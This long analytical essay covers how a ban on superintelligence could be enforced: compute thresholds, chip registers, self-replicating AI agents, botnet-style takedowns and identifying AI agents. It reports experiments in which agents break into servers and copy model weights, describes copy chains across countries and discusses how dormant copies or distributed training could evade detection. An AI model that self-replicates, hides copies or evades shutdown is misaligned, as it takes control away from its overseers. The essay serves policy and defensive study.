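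The lawyer accepts that courts often work with vague terms, but argues that society might not survive a mistake about superintelligence, as it can a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, as multinationals do when they arrange their taxes to stay just within the law. The essay therefore recommends banning the steps that lead to a dangerous system and imposing strict liability for taking them. Other laws already work this way. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any. American exporters commit an offence if they supply restricted software without a licence, whatever they intended.

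### Defining it by the kind of mind

Under a ban on conscious machines, a prosecutor could not reliably prove consciousness until experts agreed on a test for it. Until then, much of the evidence would probably be what the system said about itself, and a developer could train a model to claim or deny having experiences. A court might then convict the maker of a chatbot that feels nothing, or acquit the maker of a system that suffers but doesn't say so.

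Sapience is easier to prove because it shows in behaviour. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning "human-level artificial intelligence", defined as AI that matches human performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks and is not confined to a narrow field. This definition relies on abilities, which testers can measure, rather than on a claim about a mind. But it does not specify how many tasks count as a wide variety, or whether the human is an average person or an expert. A company whose model reasoned as well as most people but failed at some simple puzzles could argue that the ban did not apply. To settle such cases, a statute would have to name the tests and the pass marks.

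### Defining it by performance on tests

If the law named specific tests, a prosecutor would only have to show that a system had reached the forbidden score. The LessWrong essay favours such definitions and suggests, as examples, forbidding systems that can copy themselves, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

Scher and colleagues would also have preferred to limit what AI systems can do. They chose not to because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing a model means running it, so by the time a court has the evidence, the weights exist and someone could steal them. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by letting officials examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of an unfinished model. Officials might notice a worrying ability during training, but only if the developer had declared the training.

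Tests can also miss an ability that is already there. Miotti's treaty recognises that new ways of wording a model's instructions, or prompts, can make it more capable. Suppose a model fails every test for forbidden abilities in March and its developer lawfully publishes the weights. In June, a user discovers a prompt that lets it pass. Thousands of people now possess an illegal system, even though its weights have not changed.

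### Defining it by what went into making it

Inspectors can measure training computation before a model is finished. A prosecutor could prove the number of operations from the developer's records, or estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Chip purchases might give warning months earlier. The MIRI draft presumes intent from unauthorised training, so the prosecutor would not have to prove intent separately.

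A limit of this kind is called a FLOP threshold, after the floating-point operations that AI chips perform. The LessWrong essay calls computation caps a blunt proxy and predicts that company lawyers will find ways around them. Yet its model of good drafting is nuclear treaties, and one of its examples is the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as a significant quantity. Plutonium, like computation, is an input, and inspectors can weigh it without knowing what weapon anyone might make from it.

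A fixed threshold suits plutonium better than computation in one respect. Eight kilograms of plutonium can do about as much damage now as it could ten years ago, whereas the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. A FLOP threshold could therefore permit a dangerous model if its developer found an efficient way to train it. It could also forbid a harmless one, such as a very large model that only forecasts the weather, unless officials granted an exception.

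A model's danger also depends on its subject. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

The compute thresholds already in force trigger duties rather than bans. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Miotti proposed 10²⁴ in 2023 and co-wrote a proposal for 10²⁷ in 2025.

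Nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous system, so a thousandfold disagreement is not surprising. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because it was slightly below what developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models below that level to be safe with the training methods of the time, and wanted some margin in case methods improved.

### How inspectors would check

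A limit on operations is only enforceable if inspectors know where the chips are. The MIRI draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip rated at 990 trillion operations a second. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these groups, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that owners could not claim that chips were broken and keep using them.

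New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic industry makes tracking harder, but Koopmanschap and Barten think it is still feasible today and that a secret factory for frontier AI chips would currently be too large and complex to build.

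Inspectors could use cameras inside a declared facility, measure its electricity consumption and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. A company planning to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, half the limit, would have to submit its code and data in advance. The inspectors would check that the company used only methods on an approved list.

Other sites would face challenge inspections if credible information suggested a violation. In the treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the treaty's council raised the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide large enough to hold 100 H100s, so inspectors could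 not find hidden chips by visiting sites at random and would need information about where to look.

### How long illegal training would take

The number of chips determines how quickly someone could break the 10²⁴ limit. Chips rarely reach their rated speed during training, so this estimate assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rating. At that speed, one chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days, to reach the limit. A thousand chips would need 29 days, and 16 chips would need about five years.

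Scher and colleagues make the more optimistic assumption that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed for it. Sixteen chips would then need two years. The table applies both assumptions to larger sites and includes Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detecting them.

| H100-equivalents | Time at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | Time on the faster assumption | How visible the site is |
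|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Mostly detectable by satellite |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 10 months | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Owner need not declare it |

Larger sites are easier to see, but they could also break the limit sooner. A site with 10,000 chips could do so in three days, so inspectors would have to find it during construction or soon after the chips arrived. They would have longer to find a site with 100 chips, but little would be visible from outside.

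Large data centres stand out because of their cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on such a small building. In one test on satellite images, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 chips depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

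Ownership records can help find sites that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Better records could probably identify the owners of all but about a million. Those remaining chips are unlikely to be in one place, but 1 percent of them would be enough for a 10,000-chip site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner was deliberately hiding it.

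Small sites are also a greater danger than the table suggests. Using a simulation, Rahman calculates that training spread across several of them could exceed 10²⁴ operations within two years, even if each stayed below the 16-chip line. The largest published training run of this kind used a little under half that many operations.

Rahman's main remedy is a register that covers most chips, including those in small groups. Spreading training out wastes computation, so an offender would need more chips and would find it harder to keep them all off the register. Manufacturers could also build chips that prove roughly where they are, which would alert the authorities if thousands stopped reporting at once. Rahman would also limit the memory as well as the speed of undeclared chips, and protect whistleblowers. The register would fill a gap in the MIRI draft, which asks countries only to make reasonable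 efforts to monitor sales of loose chips.

### Running a finished model takes few chips

All these checks apply to training, but a model that took months to train on a thousand chips can run on very few. In Rahman's simulation, a model at the 10²⁴ limit has 91 billion weights. At one byte per weight it takes up 91 gigabytes, so two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it. A user would probably want a few more chips for speed and working space, but still well under the 16 that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared.

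Limits on training would not help inspectors detect a running model that someone had trained before they arrived, that someone had stolen, or that had copied itself to another machine. A ban on possessing forbidden models would apply, but police would be looking for something that fits on one computer.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new AI system is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought this mattered less because existing models did not seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then. Scher and colleagues warn that if a dangerous model already exists, governments would need controls on its use that are more invasive than controls on training.

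### Better methods lower the safe limit

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Scher and colleagues use this estimate, as did Rahman in May 2026. It covers only the initial stage of training, so it probably understates the total improvement.

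At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 10²³ in two years, and 16 chips could train it in under seven months at the slower speed in the table. In four years, the same chips could train it in about three weeks. The margin that Scher and colleagues left may already be gone. In August 2025, they used China's DeepSeek-V3 as one of their guides. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency tripled over the following year, a developer could have matched that model by August 2026 without exceeding their limit.

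Officials could respond by lowering the thresholds, as both MIRI's and Miotti's drafts allow, but they would also have to look for smaller groups of chips. To give the same protection, a threshold of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt would be possible and think would be wrong.

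The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would delay that point. Rahman assumes they would slow improvement to 50 percent a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given ability would take nearly six years to fall to a tenth, compared with about two years now. But no such law has been tried, so the 50 percent figure is a guess. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of seven.

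### Published weights cannot be recalled

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Many had published the weights, and a treaty cannot retrieve files that people around the world have downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using these models, so their draft relies on its limit of 10²³ operations for further training. That limit would also be hard to enforce, because sixteen undeclared chips could perform that many operations in about six months.

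How much a ban could still prevent depends partly on how far published models lag behind private ones. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

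These figures may be too low. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Applying that correction to Epoch AI's average would give a lag of nearly eight months.

Even eight months is a short time to pass a law. If a company released a closed model that turned out to be dangerous, and governments took a year to agree on a ban, then at the present pace anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model before the ban took effect. Governments could gain time by first restricting the publication of model weights, since closed weights stay with a known company that inspectors can visit. A ban on large-scale training, if it came before anyone had built a dangerous model, would hold back both open and closed developers.

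### Which systems a ban could catch

A ban based on computation has a good chance of stopping a company that plans to train a large new model in a known data centre. Inspectors could see the proposal and the chips before training began, and a court could judge the case by counting operations. Inspectors would probably also find most undeclared sites with 10,000 chips or more, unless a government was helping to hide them. Finding sites with around 1,000 chips would depend on sales records and informants.

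A ban could not reliably stop someone from running a finished model on a few chips or modifying a published one. It would also miss a developer who had found a much more efficient way to train. These systems might be illegal under a definition based on outcome or ability, but inspectors would have no dependable way to find them before they ran.

Nobody knows which group the first sapient system would belong to. Inspectors might well prevent it if making one takes far more than 10²⁴ operations even with the best available methods, but they probably could not if someone can make one by modifying a model that is already public. This uncertainty gives a government that wants a ban a reason to act before models that could be modified this way are public.

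Legislators could also limit the ban to what inspectors can check. When governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963, they left underground tests legal because these were hard to detect. An AI treaty could cover only large new training runs and leave small-scale use to national law. Such a treaty would be easier to enforce, but it would not cover an agent already running on a few chips.

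## Can an AI that copies itself to other machines be shut down?

The owner of a computer can stop an AI agent on it by ending the program or cutting the power. This is not enough once the agent has copied its weights and software to another machine and started them there. Officials would then have to find every copy, because any copy left running could copy itself again. Their chances depend on what a copy needs to keep running and who controls those resources.

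### What a copy needs

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into four tasks. The agent has to obtain its weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new hardware, and keep its access to that hardware without coming back under human control.

An agent that runs on a closed model would struggle to copy itself, because the developer keeps the model's weights on its own guarded servers. If the agent could not steal those weights, it might install an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on another machine and pass on its instructions and memory. The new agent would probably be less capable than the original, and would share the original's goals only as far as those instructions conveyed them.

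Suitable hardware is fairly cheap to rent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used several sizes of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from China. One takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100 chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller one needs a single A100, an older chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. An agent could earn or steal that money, or break into someone else's server and avoid paying.

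Most of these needs give someone a chance to intervene. The developer can guard the weights, a bank can freeze the money and a hosting company can close the account. A complete copy on a hacked server already has the weights and doesn't need money or a hosting account, but it still depends on the server's owner not noticing it.

### How well current models can do it

The AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench's 20 types of task. On 15 of them, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This threshold is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts would meet it. It suits an agent that can keep trying, but a single failure might expose one that is trying to hide.

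None of the models could fool an identity check of the kind banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would last and to get past realistic protections on model weights. The institute tested each step separately and simulated outside services such as cloud providers where it could, so a model that passed every test might still fail to complete the whole sequence. But some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

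The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping access. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Air and colleagues note that the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

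Air and colleagues, who work with the Californian group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They instructed an agent to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of an AI model there, then left the agent to work alone.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
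| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent took nine months and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. However, the Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model that the researchers had supplied, while their own weights stayed on their developers' servers. Only the Qwen agents copied their own weights.

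In a further experiment, a Qwen agent on a rented computer in Canada copied itself to one in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. Such chains would often fail. In separate laboratory runs, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19 percent of the time at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third.

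The targets were much easier than a well-run company's network. Air and colleagues gave each server a single simple weakness and no defences, told the agent where to find it, and made sure the server had the chips the model needed. They think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have such chips and are easy to break into.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes his view that an agent moving 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. This objection is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for cloud providers and AI companies, which routinely move files of that size and own many of the suitable chips. Real organisations are also not always well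 defended, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

AI copies might eventually run without data centres. Anthropic published a study on 12 October 2026 about cheap household devices with poor security, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete the steps of replication separately but struggled with the full sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the full sequence in tests that the researchers had simplified by removing some of the security steps.

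Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* reports that those stronger models ran on separate computers rather than on the household devices. The researchers did get a model to run across 15 TV boxes. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* describes another test, in which a model with 9 billion weights got AI software working on eight of nine types of hardware.

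Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but called this a rough projection. Its researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that university researchers have built a prototype virus that runs its AI model on the computers it infects.

### Orders to hosting companies

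The quickest way to stop an escaped copy would be to ask whoever runs the machine to shut it down. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's server remotely, and few would want to keep a customer who pays with stolen money. If a provider refused, a court might order it to suspend the server, and so could the department that the American bill to ban superintelligence would create.

The order has to name the right servers. Air and colleagues list signs a provider could look for, including large file transfers, unusual use of AI chips and network scanning. But many lawful customers also move large models and run them on AI chips. In the tests, the agents transferred files by several methods and set up each copy differently, which would make it harder to search for a single pattern. Finding a public model's weights on a server would prove little, because lawful users store the same files.

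Hosting companies may also not know what is on their machines. Investigators faced this problem with Emotet, a botnet, or network of infected computers, that criminals controlled remotely. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about more than 45 compromised internet addresses. It also alerted authorities in over 50 countries to hundreds more. Most of the servers that distributed the malware seemed to belong to people who did not know it was there.

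A provider that finds one copy of an AI agent should expect others. If the copies are in contact, closing one copy's account could alert the rest. Investigators might do better to watch the first copy for a few hours and record which machines it contacts, but it might copy itself again in that time.

### Seizing servers and money

Police can seize a server if its operator will not cooperate or is part of the crime. They can also seize money. In 2023, American authorities seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency during an operation against another botnet, Qakbot (U.S. Department of Justice, *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*). An agent that lost its money would soon lose any servers it rented, when the period it had paid for ran out.

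Neither kind of seizure would work well against copies on hacked machines. These copies pay no rent, and they might run on thousands of TV boxes in the homes of people who have done nothing wrong. Police could not collect all those boxes, and most owners would object to losing them.

### Removing copies with a warrant

A court can instead let police enter computers over the internet and remove the software. In the United States, Rule 41, which governs federal search warrants, usually allowed a judge to authorise a search only within the judge's own district. This was a problem when nobody knew where a computer was. In April 2016 the Supreme Court sent Congress an amendment to solve this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016).

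The amendment is now Rule 41(b)(6) of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*. A judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can issue a warrant to search storage media remotely, and to seize or copy information, inside or outside that district. There are two grounds:

- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or the information is.
- The investigation concerns damage to computers under the federal hacking statute, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

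The first ground would fit a copy that hides its location, for example by routing its traffic through other machines. The second would fit an agent that had broken into computers across the country. One warrant could then cover all of its copies, so investigators would not need to ask a judge in each district.

Neither ground covers every copy. Suppose an agent rents ten servers from a known company in Virginia and pays for them honestly. It has not concealed its location or damaged a computer. Investigators could apply to a judge in Virginia for an ordinary warrant, but they would still need evidence of a crime, and there may be no crime if no law forbids running the agent.

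A harder case is an agent that breaks into computers without any human intending it. Criminal statutes apply to persons, and the law treats AI systems as objects, so a defence lawyer could argue that no crime had taken place. Investigators could probably still get a warrant at the start of an investigation, because the rule only requires that activities related to a crime "may have occurred", and they would not yet know whether someone had released the agent deliberately. A legislature could remove the doubt by letting judges issue warrants against dangerous software without evidence of a crime.

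The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying, but not deleting. Courts have still approved removal. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that American authorities in the Qakbot case obtained court orders to seize servers and to remove the malware from infected devices.

The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that drafted the amendment that both grounds raised serious questions. One worry about remote removal is that police enter the computers of victims, who are not suspects and may not know about the search, and a faulty removal tool could damage those computers. The owner of a computer may also have installed the same open-weight model that the agent runs on for lawful use, and a tool that deleted every copy of the weights would destroy the owner's property as well as the agent.

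### The Emotet and Qakbot takedowns

Emotet spread through spam emails and installed other criminals' software on the computers it infected. Foreign police gained access to its servers and found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that it appeared to have infected between April 2020 and January 2021. More than 45,000 of these were in the United States.

Emotet's software regularly contacted the botnet's servers for updates, so police did not have to break into the infected computers one at a time. In January 2021, police replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written, and the infected computers downloaded it at their next update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators. An uninstall process ran on roughly one million computers on 25 April, according to SecurityWeek. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that the file did not remove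 other malware that Emotet had already installed.

The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. It redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which made infected computers download an uninstaller. SC Media reported that the FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. Accounts differ on how many were cleaned. Vumetric's *Qakbot botnet disrupted, malware removed from 700,000+ victim computers* (2023) gives 700,000, while Krebs on Security wrote of tens of thousands. The lower figure may be closer to the number cleaned by the day of the announcement, since a computer had to be switched on and connected to receive the file.

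Vumetric also reports that the authorities seized 52 of Qakbot's servers. Police could use these servers to send instructions to hundreds of thousands of machines.

### Why a complete AI copy is harder to remove

Emotet and Qakbot depended on central servers because human criminals made the decisions and had to send them out. A complete AI copy makes its own decisions. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each copy had the full weights, ran on its own machine and needed nothing from outside once the transfer was finished. Police would have no update server to take over, so they would have to find a way into each computer separately or persuade each owner to clean it.

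A botnet's operators may also be unable to rebuild it after a takedown if police have arrested everyone with the source code. The journalist Aaron Schaffer quotes an analyst who made this point about Emotet. Every complete copy of an AI agent contains everything needed to make more copies, so officials could not rely on arresting its makers to stop it.

The number of copies that survive therefore matters. Suppose an agent has 10,000 copies and officials remove 99 percent of them. If every copy makes one new copy a day, the remaining 100 will grow back to 10,000 in about a week. At one new copy a month, it would take about seven months, which might give officials enough time to find the rest. Anthropic expects replication on household devices to be slow.

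Even without a central off switch, the population of copies will shrink if each copy makes fewer than one working copy, on average, before someone removes it. Air and colleagues found that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days, so it would need only about 0.4 percent of them to succeed to replace itself. If owners found intruders within a day, more than 4 percent would have to succeed.

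These figures hold only if the agent always has another server to attack, which is unlikely while it needs expensive chips. They still suggest that faster detection could be as useful as better protection against break-ins. Cutting detection time from ten days to one would make survival ten times harder for the agent, even if it remained just as good at breaking in.

Some AI agents would be easier to remove than others. Those that depend on a closed model stop when the developer cuts off their access. If copies share a bank account or exchange messages through one website, police could take over that account or website. A cautious agent might avoid such links, but it would then find it harder to coordinate its copies.

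The most capable models are also easier for the authorities to find because they need many expensive chips. A chip register of the kind Rahman proposes would show officials where to look first, though it would not help them find an agent running on a group of TV boxes.

### Copies in other countries

The authorities needed nine countries to bring down Emotet. Six, including the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, took direct action, while Lithuania, Sweden and Ukraine assisted. Each police force could act against servers on its own territory. Rule 41(b)(6) lets an American judge issue a warrant to search computers outside the judge's district, but the warrant gives the FBI no authority under another country's law.

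The botnet's design solved part of this problem. Computers all over the world downloaded the police file from servers that the police already controlled, so officers did not have to break into computers in countries that had not agreed to it. A complete AI copy would not download an uninstaller this way. To remove a copy from a server in another country, officials would need that country's help or would have to act without its permission.

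Some governments may refuse to help. Schaffer reported that American police often struggle to arrest hackers because many live in countries, such as Russia, that are unwilling to assist. Sheltering an AI agent would take even less effort, since a government could leave the server running. It might do so because it distrusts the foreign officials who call the agent dangerous, or because it wants to use the agent.

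A government has more reason to help stop a self-replicating agent than a criminal gang. A gang can leave its host country alone, but an agent looking for chips might attack computers anywhere, including those of the government sheltering it. Most states therefore have an interest in removing the agent, although a state that believed it could control the agent's copies might think otherwise.

If a government still refused, other countries could block traffic from the servers involved. This might slow the agent, but the agent could route its traffic through machines elsewhere. Those countries could also impose sanctions or disable the servers with a cyberattack. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accepts that dealing with an AI established across borders would require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty. The MIRI draft's provision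 for military attacks would be little help, since it covers only those trying to build superintelligence, and the owner of a computer running the agent may be another victim.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers what a government could do if ordinary measures failed against an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none is a reliable solution, and all carry great uncertainty and a risk of catastrophic damage.

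A government could try to shut down the AI with an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. But the pulse would affect hospital computers as well as the rogue AI's. Machines that survived could run the AI again once they had electricity, so a government might do enormous harm to its own population and still not remove every copy. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

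Another is to shut down the global internet, perhaps by interfering with the protocols that pass traffic between its separate networks. According to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, Vermeer thinks this could be practically impossible because the internet has so many cables and so much built-in redundancy. A successful shutdown would stop the AI from spreading for a while, but complete copies would keep running on individual machines. Police couldn't remove them remotely, and owners would have to clean their computers without online help.

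The third measure is for a government to release a specialised AI program that would find the rogue AI's copies and disable them. The program would have to enter computers around the world without their owners' permission, as the rogue AI had done. 112.ua also reports the concern that the rogue AI might exploit the program. Officials could then have to stop both systems.

The internet shutdown would also hinder the hunter program, which needs a working network to travel. A government might cut off a few regions and use defensive AI inside them. That would be less dangerous than a global release, but the companies that own the machines would have to cooperate, and Vermeer's three measures are meant to work without that kind of cooperation.

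### Preparing for an emergency

Governments have hardly begun to plan for loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

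They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Governments should track computing resources and consider requiring developers to report incidents. Developers should decide in advance who makes decisions in an emergency, practise their plans, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. These steps are sensible, but the developer can carry out most of them only while the AI is still on its own servers. Once copies are on other people's machines, the developer may be unable to switch them off, even if it knows more about the model than anyone else.

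RAND has also rehearsed how the US government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the participants had to work out what it meant for national security and recommend what to do.

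Gruetzemacher has a more detailed plan for responding to a loss of control. He separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately resists. For accidents, such as many trading agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. Companies could install these now with little political difficulty, but the breakers would not stop a copy on a hacked server, because the agent controls the software there.

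Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of measures against an AI that resists, ranked by severity. The mildest include closer monitoring, isolating particular machines and using defensive AI. The next class includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, with several countries acting together. In the most extreme class, governments would cut off electricity and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He warns that losing electricity could directly affect life support for billions of people.

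Defensive AI appears in the mildest class here but among the last resorts in Vermeer's paper, probably because the two differ in scale. A company that runs a defensive program on its own network is using an ordinary security tool, which it can stop if something goes wrong. If a government releases such a program across the world, it has many of the same problems as the agent it is used against.

Gruetzemacher also separates containment from what he calls neutralisation. Containment stops the AI from operating freely, for example by cutting off a network. Neutralisation removes the threat, and has to happen before officials restore the network, because otherwise the AI could operate freely again. An AI might leave inactive copies on scattered devices to restart later. An inactive copy uses no computing power and sends no messages, so the signs that Air and colleagues describe would not reveal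 it. Officials would have to search storage for the weights, and might never know whether they had found every copy.

Governments could settle some of the legal questions before an emergency. A treaty could let each member's police remove a dangerous agent from computers in other member countries, if they immediately notified the host country and left the owners' files alone. National laws could say whether a warrant permits deletion and who pays if the removal tool damages a computer. They could also require officials to preserve at least one copy of the agent, with its memory, as evidence of who released it. Without such rules, officials would have to negotiate with dozens of governments while the agent made a new copy every hour.

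Better security would help even without such a treaty. Somani and colleagues recommend stronger protection for model weights, which would make it harder for a closed model to escape. This would do nothing about open-weight models, so for household devices Anthropic recommends stronger security, monitoring for unusual network traffic and isolating infected machines. Manufacturers had reason to do this long before AI agents existed, because ordinary botnets use the same devices.

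## Can an AI that hides its identity be recognised?

Officials can make little use of a warrant or a shutdown order until they know what to target. An AI agent that hides its identity might pose as a human customer, an ordinary program or a different agent. An investigator has to find out whether an AI is involved, which model or instance it is, and who runs it.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A bank may know whose account a payment came from without knowing whether the customer or the customer's AI agent made it. Police who find a public model's weights on a hacked server know which model was there, but anyone could have downloaded it. The EU's AI Act can oblige companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may still not know which one.

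Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's acts and a human "thin" identity, and the boundary between one agent and another "thick" identity. Courts need thin identity to make a person pay, and thick identity to penalise one agent without penalising another by mistake. In their story about the household assistant, the trail leads to an agent that nobody claims and that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". The name doesn't establish which agent acted, because any program could have supplied the same text.

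### Why software can shed an identity

A fraudster who moves to another city keeps the same face and fingerprints, and needs years to build new references and a credit history. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction" and argue that human accountability depends on it. An AI agent has almost none, because after a sanction it could copy itself, obtain new credentials and carry on, as the director of a failed business can set up a "phoenix company" to continue trading without the old debts.

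Leibo and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by the computer scientist John Douceur, who concluded that, under realistic conditions, a network without a trusted authority cannot rule out false identities. Such a network could check that its members are separate by setting each one a hard calculation, but a participant with the computing power of 1,000 ordinary members could pass as 1,000 members. If the network tests members at different times, the same participant can reuse its equipment and pass as any number. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve this, because someone with enough false identities can use them to vouch for more.

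This is why proposals for identifying agents usually include a registrar. Leibo and colleagues also suggest a permanent record of which agent created which, so that a copy could inherit the bad reputation of the original. An agent might count as new only if it started from default settings, carried over no memory and had its own digital keys. Even then, a sanctioned operator's new agents could start on probation. These rules work for copies that someone registers honestly, but if an agent secretly copied itself and applied as a newcomer, the registrar would have to notice the resemblance.

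### One banned instance among 1,000

Suppose an insurance company runs 1,000 instances of one model to sell policies. They have the same weights and instructions, but each has its own customers and memory. Instance 417 lies to a customer about what her policy covers, and a court bans it.

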